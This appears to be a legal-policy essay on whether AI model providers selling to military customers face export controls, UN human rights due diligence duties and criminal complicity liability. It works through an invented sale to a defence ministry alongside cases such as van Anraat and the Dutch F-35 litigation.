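Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model's abilities by distillation, which means asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can reverse-engineer object code, yet giving it to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. This argument is good for foreigners in the United States but weaker for users abroad, since sending object code out of the country is still an export. Distillation is also a practical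 concern, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do it.

An American provider still can't ignore its remote customers, because section 744.6 applies even when nothing is exported. It forbids American companies to "support" military-intelligence users in the restricted countries without a licence, and support includes performing a service that the company knows may help them. If a provider knew that Chinese military intelligence was behind an account, it would be risky to argue that the rule didn't apply because the model's weights had stayed in the United States.

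BIS controls remote access to chips without settling the argument about models. Under its November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The control applies to the hardware, which crosses a border. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, even if the chips never move. The hypothetical ministry makes a similar change when it goes from using its model for summaries to using it for target lists, but no equivalent rule covers the model.

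Export law might also apply to a model's answers. The regulations control "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model gave a user abroad the unpublished method for making a controlled radar part, the answer could be an export even if access to the model was not. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some outputs. Lutnick's letter did not rest on this theory, because it named the two models and no particular kind of answer. The theory would also be hard to apply, because published information is mostly outside the rules. The provider would need to know whether an answer had already been published as well as whether it was dangerous, and a usage classifier that looks for hacking requests doesn't check for publication.

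Export rules can also be hard to apply because they depend on a customer's nationality, location and identity, while a consumer account may reveal little more than an email address and a payment card. The order of 26 June was easier to follow than the first one because it named organisations. Most military customers are also easy to identify, since a defence ministry signs a contract in its own name. Front companies, resellers and officers who open personal accounts are harder to identify. For exports of some advanced chips to China, a rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. That condition applies to buyers of chips, not to companies selling access to a model.

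### Whom the checks protect

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, also combines a list with catch-all clauses. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The definition of military end use is narrow, and mainly covers building the item into weapons or using equipment to develop, produce or maintain them. A ministry's use of a language model to read intelligence reports might well fall outside that definition, even in an embargoed country.

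Article 5 is more unusual because it concerns the people a product may be used on. It covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If an exporter is aware of such a use "according to its due diligence findings", it must notify the authorities. That wording implies that the exporter has investigated, but the article doesn't set out the steps or state plainly what happens if it hasn't. European Commission guidelines from 2024 provide some of the missing detail. They advise exporters to consider how a product could be misused and who will end up with it.

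The article would rarely apply to a general-purpose model, because a cyber-surveillance item has to be "specially designed" for covertly watching people through their data. An integrator's program for sifting intercepted messages could meet that test even if the model inside it does not. The duty applies to exporters in the EU, so it matters more to a French provider such as Mistral than to an American one selling from the United States.

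An American provider's existing duties are fairly modest. It has to check its customers' names against the government's lists of restricted parties, follow up red flags, apply for a licence if it knows of a restricted end use, and obey any letter from BIS. The name check depends on officials keeping the lists current. According to S&P Global, as of July 2026 BIS had not added anyone to its main export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

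American officials sometimes use these rules to protect people abroad. In 2019 the Commerce Department blacklisted SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, over the repression of Uyghurs. But the catch-all rules start from a list of adversary countries, and in June officials were worried that a rival's intelligence service would get the models, not about what a friendly government might do with them.

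In the invented sale, the provider sends the model's weights through the integrator to the defence ministry of a friendly country. That is an export, but the provider needs no licence for the model itself, because model weights are no longer on the control list and the military end-use rules do not cover the country. That would be true even if the provider knew for certain that the ministry would use the model to rank buildings for attack. The integrator's finished system may need a licence as a military item, with the usual end-user certificate. If the provider learned that Chinese military intelligence was using the same model to translate newspapers, it would need a licence to continue.

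## The United Nations' due diligence guidance for arms companies

Export law would allow the provider in the hypothetical sale to send its model to a friendly defence ministry without assessing who might be harmed. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights would require it to make that assessment and repeat it when circumstances change, because a customer that was safe in peacetime may become unsafe during a war.

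Few arms companies have applied the Principles to what their customers do with weapons. In August 2022 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, tried to change that with *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, a short, non-binding note for governments and companies.

The Working Group defines the arms sector broadly enough to include companies that don't think of themselves as arms makers. Its examples include software and cloud services that armed forces use together with weapons. The note came out three months before ChatGPT, so the experts almost certainly weren't thinking of language models, and they mention AI only in a footnote on new kinds of weapons. Still, a model inside an intelligence system that helps choose targets fits the definition fairly well, though one that answers questions about soldiers' pensions probably doesn't.

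### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

How a company should respond to a harm depends on its involvement. If its own activities cause the harm, as when a weapons factory poisons a village's water, the company should stop the harm and help remedy the damage.

A company contributes to harm if it helps or encourages someone else to do it. For example, its technicians might maintain bombers after learning that the air force uses them against villages. The company should stop contributing, press the air force to end the attacks, and help provide a remedy.

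A company's product can also be directly linked to harm that the company did not contribute to. If an air force with a good record unexpectedly hits a clinic, the missile's maker should still try to prevent a repeat. But it has no responsibility to provide a remedy, as the law firm Debevoise and the human rights consultancy Enodo explain in *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017).

A lot of money can therefore depend on whether a company contributed to a harm or was only linked to it, and the Principles do not define the boundary precisely. Amnesty International's *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019) discusses a strike in Yemen in which a guided bomb made by Raytheon hit a group of houses and killed 16 civilians. Amnesty argues that Raytheon's product was at least directly linked to the harm, and that the company could be said to be contributing because the violations continued and it kept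 doing business with the Saudi forces.

On this view, a company that keeps doing the same thing can go from being linked to harm to contributing to it once it learns what its customer does. This reading is reasonable because the Principles count omissions among a company's activities, but it doesn't specify how many bad strikes it takes for a company to be contributing.

### Leverage and when to leave

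The Principles define leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company should use the leverage it has or, if it lacks leverage, try to gain it, for instance by offering the customer training or acting together with other suppliers. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, but first assess whether leaving would itself hurt people. Ruggie (2016), the Principles' main author, wrote in a letter that termination "must be an option", particularly when abuses are severe and nothing improves in a reasonable time.

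The United Nations text makes some allowance for "crucial" relationships, meaning those that supply something essential to the business that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. A sole supplier of chips fits this definition better than a customer who pays well, so a provider could not easily justify staying in a relationship by pointing to the size of a defence contract. A company that does stay should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the legal and financial consequences.

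Drug companies offer the best evidence that suppliers can control what customers do. Amnesty reports that more than 50 healthcare companies acted to keep their products out of American execution chambers. Some refused to sell to prisons, made wholesalers promise not to resell to them, and audited the wholesalers. States could no longer get these drugs for executions, although some switched to other substances or methods, including electrocution. The companies had help from the European Union, which had restricted exports of some of the drugs. Prisons were presumably a tiny market for the drug companies, whereas an arms company's largest customer is usually its own government.

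On a closed network, a model provider's main leverage is its control over updates. An installed model doesn't wear out the way an aircraft does, but the ministry will want new versions because a year-old model is far behind the newest ones.

### Does a government licence settle the matter?

Arms companies usually answer questions about misuse by pointing to their government. In 2018 Amnesty wrote to 22 of them with twelve questions about how they check for human rights risks. Eight replied, and none tried to answer the questions. A spokesperson for Rolls-Royce, which makes military engines, separately said that governments decide which markets are acceptable for defence exports, and companies comply. The chairman of BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, told shareholders in 2016 that the company would stop selling to Saudi Arabia when the British government told it to.

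This argument has some merit. A government has embassies and intelligence agencies, and voters can remove it. It isn't obvious that a company's board should decide which allies a country arms.

The Working Group replies that a company's responsibility exists whether or not the state meets its own. This argument is a little circular, because the group cites the Guiding Principles to show that the Principles apply. Its practical points are stronger. Governments depend on arms companies for their own defence, value the jobs and use weapons sales to keep allies close, so they have reasons to approve sales they should refuse. The legal tests are loose enough to allow this, because a state can accept that a buyer has committed violations and still decide that a particular shipment carries no clear risk. Courts often won't review the decision. A French appeals court held that export licences were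 part of foreign policy, and Dutch and Spanish courts turned away human rights groups because the licences did not directly affect the groups.

A licence also normally permits a sale without requiring it. *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry* (Baydas, 2025) gives the example of Itochu, a Japanese trading conglomerate that had made a preliminary agreement with Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker, at the request of Japan's Defence Ministry. In February 2024, Itochu announced that it would end the cooperation after the International Court of Justice issued an order in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. The example shows that a company can decline business its government wants, although a conglomerate can give up a preliminary agreement far more easily than BAE could give up Saudi Arabia as a customer.

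Companies also argue that they cannot know or control what happens after delivery. Thales, a French arms company, told Amnesty that it couldn't recall its products or stop their use, and that customers would see any attempt as "an unacceptable breach of sovereignty". Baydas answers that arms makers often train the buyer's forces and maintain the equipment for years, and can write a duty to share information into the contract. This answer is convincing for a fighter jet, but for a model on a closed network, it applies more convincingly to the integrator than to the provider.

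A provider that runs its own service could hardly use Thales's excuse about recall, because it can switch the model off. But the complaint about sovereignty becomes stronger, because a ministry has more reason to fear a supplier that can disable its intelligence system in the middle of a war than one that can only stop sending spare parts.

The remaining objection is that a company that investigates its customers may lose sales to competitors that don't. Baydas replies that due diligence reduces legal risk and appeals to investors and employees who care about it. That may be true of some investors, but it doesn't show that a careful company gains more than it loses. The objection is a good argument for a law that requires due diligence from every seller.

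The dispute over licences is odd when the product is a model, because the provider in the hypothetical sale needs no licence and so has no approval to cite. A company selling to the Department of War usually has no such approval either.

### The State Department's guidance on surveillance products

The US government has advised companies to do more than export law requires. On 30 September 2020 the State Department published "voluntary guidance" for American businesses whose products could help a foreign government watch people (extract in US Department of State, *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles*, 2020). The Commerce Department was still directing exporters to it in BIS's *Human Rights FAQs* (2023).

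The guidance covers products that can collect or analyse sensitive information about individuals, even if the maker didn't intend them to. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020) lists data analytics among the examples. A language model that reads intelligence reports on named people would very likely be covered.

The department advised companies to consider, before a sale, how a customer could misuse the product and to research the specific agency that will use it, including by asking embassies and local organisations. They should check the country's surveillance laws and whether independent courts oversee them. If a reseller is involved, they should find out what the reseller and the final user intend to do with the product. Warning signs include a conflict in the region and a likelihood that others besides the named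 user will use the product, though a single warning sign need not end the deal.

The seller can then change the product or the contract, for example by removing a feature, limiting the product to its authorised purpose or reserving the right to end the contract if it finds misuse. The department preferred cloud access over installation on the customer's premises, and licence keys that need regular renewal over permanent ones. This matters for AI models because a military wants the opposite for a classified network.

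After the sale, the company should repeat its checks before renewing a licence or providing a new service, and when the political situation in the customer's country changes. It should investigate every complaint. If a complaint is credible and significant, the company should disable the product remotely or limit updates and support until the investigation is over. At least once a year, it should report publicly on its checks and on credible complaints.

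ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, objected to an earlier draft. It said many companies could not properly judge whether a foreign agency would use a product to violate human rights, and asked the department for more help. A small sensor maker can fairly say this, but it is much less convincing from a large AI company that already employs people to investigate misuse of its models.

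### What binding law adds and leaves out

Since 2017, France has required large companies to plan for human rights risks, and people harmed when a company fails to do so can sue. Thales responded with a plan that included mapping the risk of severe abuses, but Amnesty found no further detail in the company's first report under the law.

The European Union adopted a wider law in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, remove its common rules on civil liability, and delay compliance until 2029. For companies based outside the EU, the threshold applies only to turnover within the EU, so the law could cover the largest American providers.

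The directive would still do little about military customers. According to Linklaters' *EU sustainable finance and environmental elements of the Defence Readiness Omnibus*, the European Commission's reading is that a company need not examine what its downstream partners do with military and dual-use products once a member state has authorised the export. While governments were negotiating the text, the Berlin legal organisation ECCHR and other groups objected that arms companies already hid behind state authorisation. *Due diligence in the arms sector*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS, argues that the exemption is less clear than it looks.

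The exemption seems not to apply to an AI model whose export needed no authorisation. Even then, the directive does not cover a ministry's use of the model to choose targets, because downstream it covers only partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company.

The EU's AI Act has a plainer gap, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system sold for both civilian and military purposes remains within the Act, so a provider that sells its model to the public keeps its ordinary duties. But an intelligence system that an integrator builds for a defence ministry, and that is used only there, falls outside the Act.

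*The Militarization of Technology*, a November 2025 paper by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, examines a similar problem with facial recognition. Companies developed the technology mostly for civilian use, and armed forces now build it into their own equipment. Bromley and Maletta found that states hesitate to control technology that is already in ordinary products, that many of its developers don't know export law, and that officials struggle to police software sent electronically. They concluded that states need other tools alongside export controls, including a requirement that companies carry out human rights due diligence. All three difficulties apply to language models, although the biggest providers can no longer claim not to know export law after the events of June.

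### A due diligence file for the invented sale

Suppose the provider in the invented sale follows the Working Group's advice and the State Department's steps before it signs. The details below are made up, but each part of the file corresponds to a point in one of those two documents.

**The customer.** "The defence ministry" is too vague an answer, so the provider asks which unit will use the model and learns that it is an intelligence directorate that supplies reports to the air force. A UN report describes an air strike two years earlier that killed wedding guests after an informant made a mistake. The ministry never published an inquiry. There is also fighting on the country's border, and the Working Group wants companies to make stricter checks in armed conflict. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence for Business in Conflict-Affected Contexts* (UNDP and UN Working Group, 2022) explains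 how to do this. The provider has to understand the war as well as the customer, including who is fighting, which civilians live nearby and how earlier strikes went wrong.

This doesn't rule out the sale, but the provider should first ask the ministry how it checks an informant's claim before acting on it, and who investigates mistakes. If the ministry refuses to answer, the provider can take that into account while it can still decline the sale.

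**Foreseeable misuse.** The obvious risk is that officers will start using the model to produce target lists as well as summaries. A less obvious risk is that the summaries themselves will leave out doubts recorded in the original reports. A report may say that an untested source thinks fighters sleep in a certain house, and the model may summarize this as fact. An officer reading two hundred summaries may not go back to the original. The provider can test for this by giving the model sample reports of known reliability and counting how often its summaries omit a warning about the source. It should also ask the integrator whether summaries will feed into targeting software.

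The Guiding Principles ask companies to consult the people who might be harmed. A provider can't realistically consult villagers near the border about a secret intelligence system. In such cases, the Principles suggest consulting independent experts or human rights defenders instead. For example, a local lawyer who has documented air strikes could explain how mistakes happen without learning anything about the contract.

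The provider has a contract only with the integrator, so it makes the sale conditional on a separate agreement signed by the ministry. One clause might read: "The user may use the model to translate and summarise reports. The user may not use it to propose, select or rank people or places for attack unless the provider agrees in writing." The ministry also agrees to keep logs and to let a security-cleared auditor read a sample of them on its premises every three months. The software needs a new licence key every ninety days. A ministry with a copy of the weights could bypass the key, but only deliberately and probably with the integrator's help.

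**Monitoring.** Besides using the auditor's sample, the provider watches for other warning signs. If the integrator asks for help making the model return map coordinates in a fixed format, somebody is probably using it for something other than a reading list. The provider also assigns a named employee to follow news and UN reports about the border, since journalists may well notice a problem first, as they did before Microsoft reviewed its Israeli military contracts. The file sets dates for full reassessments and requires an extra one if the war spreads, the government changes or the ministry wants a more capable model.

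**Complaints.** A woman whose house has been destroyed does not know that a language model summarised a report about it, so the usual web form for reporting a faulty product would be useless to her. The provider therefore accepts complaints about an incident, identified by date and place, in the local language and through organisations she might trust. It then has to ask the ministry whether the model handled any of the intelligence behind the strike, but the ministry may say that this is secret. Soldiers and the integrator's engineers are more likely to know, so the provider needs a way for them to report misuse anonymously.

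The provider writes down its conditions for suspending or ending the agreement in advance, because it will later be under pressure to ignore them. If the ministry blocks an audit, the provider withholds updates until the audit takes place. If the auditor finds target lists, the provider does not renew the key until the ministry has stopped making them and explained how it used them. The provider ends the agreement if the ministry commits a second breach or refuses to investigate a credible report of civilian deaths.

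Cutting off the model could itself get people killed, for example if the directorate also uses it to translate warnings about attacks on its own towns. The Guiding Principles tell companies to weigh such effects before they leave. The provider might therefore keep a translation-only version running for a month. When the provider leaves, it can demand that the ministry delete every copy of the model, but it cannot reliably confirm that the ministry has done so.

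Suppose the auditor finds the officer's request for a ranked list of buildings. The ministry insists that this was only a summary, but that defense is weak because the contract forbids ranking places for attack. If the provider suspends the key and asks what happened to the buildings on the list, it is roughly following the Principles. If it renews the key to protect the contract, and the next list leads to a strike on a family home, it will struggle to claim that its product was merely linked to the harm.

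The file could also be used as evidence in court. According to the United Nations commentary, careful due diligence should help a company defend itself against legal claims, but the company should not assume that it removes liability. The auditor's report would show that the provider had checked on its customer, but a prosecutor could also use it to prove that the provider knew about the target lists when it renewed the key.

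## The Dutch conviction of a chemical supplier to Iraq, and what complicity requires

Criminal courts have occasionally held a supplier responsible for what a customer did with an ordinary industrial product. The best-documented modern example is the case of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq a chemical that it made into mustard gas. Dutch judges convicted him of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, although both charges concerned the same chemical and many of the same attacks.

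### What van Anraat sold and what he knew

The chemical was thiodiglycol. Manufacturers use it in inks and dyes, but one more reaction turns it into mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. According to the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), van Anraat bought more than 1,100 metric tons of it in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries.

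His first shipment arrived around the summer of 1985. Iraq's other suppliers had stopped by then, so its mustard gas programme depended entirely on him. The Hague Court of Appeal calculated that he supplied at least 38 percent of the thiodiglycol Iraq received between 1980 and 1988.

Iraqi forces used the gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against Iraq's own Kurds. Van Anraat's charges covered attacks in 1987 and 1988 on three Kurdish villages in Iraq and five villages in Iran, according to Sluiter and Yau's *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes*. The best-known attack, on Halabja in March 1988, killed thousands of civilians.

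The appeal judges found that van Anraat knew that Iraq was making mustard gas from his shipments and that it had already used such gas in the war. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, they concluded that he was well aware Iraq would use it again. In a later civil judgment, published on the Dutch courts' website Rechtspraak (2015), the court took it as established that he knew during 1984, and in any case in 1986, where the chemical was going and what it was for. Both dates are before the attacks in the charges, which began in April 1987.

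According to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009), the Supreme Court also relied on his continued role as Iraq's only supplier after Halabja. This is much weaker evidence than his earlier knowledge, because the appeal judges dated his last deliveries to early 1988, around the time of the attack.

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Van Anraat knew about the gas, but the trial court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved he knew that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database. The appeal judges agreed. They did not decide exactly how much an accomplice to genocide must know, because the evidence did not meet even the least demanding standard.

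The trial court sentenced him to 15 years in December 2005. Prosecutors asked for 15 years again on appeal, but in May 2007 the judges found that the maximum for repeated offences was 20 and gave him 17. In June 2009 the Supreme Court took off six months because the proceedings had lasted so long, making the final sentence sixteen and a half years.

### The crime and the contribution

Complicity requires a crime by somebody else, a contribution to it by the accomplice, and a guilty state of mind.

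The crime was easy to establish in van Anraat's case because a treaty had banned the use of poison gas in war since 1925. But most military supplies have lawful uses. Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch timber trader, delivered rifles to the forces of Liberia's president Charles Taylor, and Dutch judges sentenced him to 19 years for complicity in war crimes. Sluiter and Yau criticise the appeal judgment because it seems to treat help with a war as help with war crimes. Soldiers can use a rifle in a lawful battle, and the judges did not ask how many of the army's operations were criminal. A language model that reads intelligence reports is much closer to a rifle than to mustard gas, because it too has lawful uses.

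Complicity does not require a decisive contribution. In 2005 the presiding judge said van Anraat could not argue that "this would have happened even without his contribution", according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. A model provider therefore can't excuse a sale by saying that a competitor would have taken the contract.

Courts disagree about how much the help must contribute to the crime. Dutch law requires only that the help made the crime easier. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required a "substantial effect" on the crime. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have variously required a substantial contribution, any effect at all, or no particular effect.

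It can also be hard to connect a product to a particular attack. Van Anraat's trial court required proof that Iraq had used his chemicals in the attacks named in the charges, and an expert with UN disarmament experience helped provide it. The appeal judges relied more on his importance to the whole programme. The judges who convicted Kouwenhoven did not determine what share of Taylor's weapons he had supplied.

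Sluiter and Yau would let courts convict without proof that the help had an actual effect on the crime, but only if it carried a significant risk. They suggest that judges consider whether the help could have made a difference, how likely a lawful use was, whether it went directly to the perpetrator, and how it compared with help from others. This seems a sensible compromise, because several suppliers shouldn't all escape conviction when nobody can prove whose goods were used, but courts also need some way to exclude a bank that lent one of those suppliers money.

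The Yugoslavia tribunal briefly imposed a condition that would have made suppliers much harder to convict. In 2013 its appeal judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had sent weapons and other support to the Bosnian Serb army, because he had not "specifically directed" this help towards the army's crimes. A different panel of the tribunal rejected that condition in 2014. Under the 2013 rule, a provider whose model mostly translated documents for an army would have had a strong defence.

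### Knowledge, accepted risk and purpose

The earlier precedent on supplier liability is the Zyklon B trial of 1946. Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg pest-control firm, sold Zyklon B, a cyanide product for killing lice and rats. The SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz. A British military court tried the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn.

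The main question at trial was whether the men knew what the gas was for. Former employees said they had seen a travel report in which Tesch described a proposal to kill Jews with the gas. Tesch denied this. The evidence against Weinbacher was more circumstantial. He ran the firm during Tesch's long absences and had access to its papers. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death. It acquitted Drosihn after its legal adviser questioned whether he could have influenced the sales at all.

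The court gave no written reasons, so the trial is an imperfect guide to the law. But its adviser told the judges to ask whether the accused knew the gas would be used to kill people, and later tribunals cited the trial in support of a **knowledge test**, under which an accomplice must know that the help assists a crime but need not want the crime to happen. Drosihn's acquittal may reassure an engineer at an AI company who maintains a model but has no say over who buys it.

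The Dutch test is easier for a prosecutor to meet. An accomplice must have knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the crime would happen. Someone who saw the danger but honestly believed the crime would not happen was careless, which is not enough for complicity. Kouwenhoven's judges held that he knew how violent Taylor's regime was and accepted the risk that its forces would use his weapons in war crimes, which included killings, rape and looting at gunpoint. Van Anraat would have been guilty under the stricter knowledge test too, because the appeal judges found that he knew what Iraq was doing with the gas.

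The **purpose test** is in Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the ICC. It covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. If that means wanting the crime to succeed, van Anraat might have escaped conviction under this test, because the Hague appeal judges thought he had acted "exclusively in pursuit of large gains" and had no sympathy for the regime's aims.

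Some lawyers read the clause less favourably to suppliers, and would say van Anraat's purpose was to help Iraq make mustard gas, even if his motive was profit. A neighbouring clause, Article 25(3)(d), also covers someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. A supplier who clearly knew of that intention could therefore still be liable at the ICC, although the court tries only individuals, not companies.

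A Swedish case may soon show how far complicity extends beyond suppliers. Prosecutors have charged Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, former leaders of Lundin Oil, with complicity in grave war crimes in what is now South Sudan. They say the company asked Sudan's government to have its army secure an area where the company was looking for oil. They allege that the two men understood that the army and allied militias would use unlawful means to do this, or were indifferent to whether they would. Both men deny the charges.

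The trial ran for 243 days, according to Stenlund's *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner* (2026). Andersen's *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet* (2026) calls it the most extensive criminal trial in Swedish history. Prosecutors also want about 2.4 billion kronor from the company, now named Orrön Energy. In *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat* (2023), the company disputes both the claim and how prosecutors calculated it.

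The court has not yet given its verdict, which it postponed from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). One of the defence lawyers told Johansson (2026), in *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, that anything except a complete acquittal was unthinkable. A conviction would matter to AI companies because the case against the two men does not depend on the sale of a weapon and the prosecutors say indifference is enough for complicity.

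### Wilful blindness

A supplier that suspects a crime may try to avoid confirming it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and many courts treat it as knowledge. The US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. American export law has a similar rule against "self-blinding".

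Wilful blindness requires suspicion, so a provider isn't wilfully blind merely because it can't see into a ministry's closed network. But if an engineer reports that officers seem to be using the model to plan attacks on civilians, and a manager tells staff to stop putting such things in writing, a prosecutor could use that instruction as evidence of deliberate avoidance. A prosecutor could also use the provider's decision to decline a monthly usage report from the integrator because of what it might show.

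The Dutch test makes the argument from wilful blindness less necessary. A manager who sees a considerable chance of a crime and renews the contract anyway may already have accepted that chance, whether or not anyone checked further. The purpose test is much harder to meet by showing wilful blindness, because a person can avoid bad news without wanting to help a criminal. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Rome Statute's definition of knowledge, which requires awareness, includes wilful blindness.

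A provider with no reason for suspicion therefore runs little criminal risk by remaining ignorant. If it already has reason for suspicion, switching off the logs could make its legal position worse. The appeal judges in The Hague said they wanted van Anraat's sentence to warn suppliers of weapons or their raw materials to be more vigilant. But the law of complicity mostly punishes suppliers for what they knew or accepted, not for merely failing to investigate.

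### The supplying state and its export licence

A separate rule, which does not apply to companies, can make a state responsible for helping another state commit an internationally wrongful act, for example by supplying arms. The rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The helping state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must also be wrongful if the helping state were to commit it. The commission's commentary adds that the state must intend its help to facilitate the act, but lawyers still argue about whether knowledge alone should be enough.

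Dutch litigation over parts for F-35 fighter jets shows how courts can intervene before anyone proves that a state was complicit. A warehouse in the Netherlands supplies parts to several countries, including Israel. In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a general licence for these deliveries with no end date. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the minister reviewed the licence and let exports to Israel continue. Three campaign groups, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, challenged that decision in court.

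The plaintiffs lost in December 2023, but in February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. It found a clear risk that Israel might use its F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law, according to the court's summary on Rechtspraak. The judges were applying the export licence conditions in the Arms Trade Treaty and European Union rules. A clear risk is much easier to show than complicity under Article 16, because nobody has to prove that a particular part went into a jet that carried out an unlawful strike.

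The Supreme Court overturned that order in October 2025, though the groups still got much of what they wanted. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, explain that the minister had no duty to reassess the licence when new facts emerged, although the court's independent adviser had argued that he did. But once the minister chose to reassess it, he had to apply the clear-risk test and stop the exports if they failed. The judges said the government should make that assessment, with the courts reviewing it afterwards, and gave the minister six weeks to redo it.

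The Supreme Court also let the three groups rely on the licensing rules, because those rules exist partly to protect civilians. This departed from earlier cases in which Dutch courts had turned human rights groups away.

After the new assessment, two ministers, de Vries and van Weel, told parliament that Israel would remain excluded from the licence and that the government would reassess the exclusion within six months. The exclusion did not cover parts sent to other countries. PAX's *Crucial victory* says that no Dutch F-35 parts had been exported "directly" to Israel since February 2024. A part could still reach an Israeli jet through another country, just as an AI model can reach a ministry through an integrator.

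An export licence gives a seller no general protection against a charge of complicity, because it permits the seller to ship goods, not to help with a crime. It may help the seller show what it believed. The seller could say that officials with access to secret intelligence had examined the buyer and found no clear risk. This argument is weaker if the seller hid something from the officials or if the licence is old. The Dutch licence dated from 2016, and the minister had no duty to review it when the war began. A seller that had followed the war in the news could hardly rely on what officials had thought seven years earlier. The provider in the invented sale would have no licence to cite.

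### The invented sale under three assumptions

Suppose an officer at the ministry asks the model for a ranked list of buildings linked to an armed group. The air force then bombs a house on the list, knowing that a family lives there and no fighters do. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, so there is a crime the provider could be complicit in.

If the model had made a mistake and the air force had honestly believed its output, killing the family might not have been a war crime, and without a crime nobody can be an accomplice. Some courts treat reckless attacks on civilians as crimes, but that wouldn't cover every such mistake. Victims might still be able to sue for damages, and the provider would still have failed to follow human rights guidance if it had ignored an obvious risk of error.

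If the air force did commit a crime, the prosecutor would have to show that the model contributed to it. Under Dutch law, making the house easier to find could be enough. The provider might answer that its model had many lawful uses, that it had sold only to the integrator, and that the ministry could have bought a similar model elsewhere. These points would matter under Sluiter and Yau's approach, but they would be much less persuasive if the prosecutor could show from records that the air force took the address straight from the list.

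The outcome would then probably depend on the provider's state of mind. The table covers only cases in which the provider kept supplying or supporting the model after learning whatever it knew.

| What the provider knew | Knowledge test | Dutch accepted-risk test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about target lists or unlawful strikes | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Credible press reports that the ministry used the model to choose civilian homes as targets | Possibly met, depending on how specific and reliable the reports were | Probably met | Probably not met without other evidence |
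| Logs that staff had read, showing that officers knew they were targeting civilians | Very likely met | Met | Uncertain, because the provider may have wanted only the income |

**A provider that knew nothing** would probably escape liability under all three tests. The Dutch test requires the supplier to have been aware of a considerable chance of war crimes. A general belief that wars are dangerous shouldn't satisfy it, though a prosecutor might argue that every supplier to an army accepts some risk of such crimes. The answer could change if the provider's own due diligence file contained warnings about this particular ministry.

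If the provider had read credible press reports, their details would matter a great deal. A report that the air force had bombed a wedding would show that the customer was dangerous, but not that the model had played any part. Several well-sourced reports that officers were using the model to pick out family homes would be much stronger evidence. If the provider then sent an update without asking any questions, Dutch judges could reasonably find that it had accepted the risk. Under the knowledge test, the provider could still argue that it had doubted the reports, unless it had deliberately avoided checking them.

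**The provider had logs.** At most, these would prove that the provider knew what was in them. A request for buildings linked to an armed group shows that officers were looking for targets, which may breach the contract but is lawful in many wars. It does not show that they meant to attack civilians. A request to find houses where fighters' children were sleeping would be far more incriminating. But a company may store millions of requests that no employee opens, so the prosecutor would also need evidence that someone had read this one, such as an alert, an email or a meeting at which staff discussed it.

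Even complete logs might not satisfy the purpose test. The provider could say that it wanted to keep a valuable customer and had no interest in where the bombs fell. Van Anraat's motive was similar. An ICC prosecutor might then turn to Article 25(3)(d), which covers an intentional contribution made with knowledge that a group intends to commit a crime.

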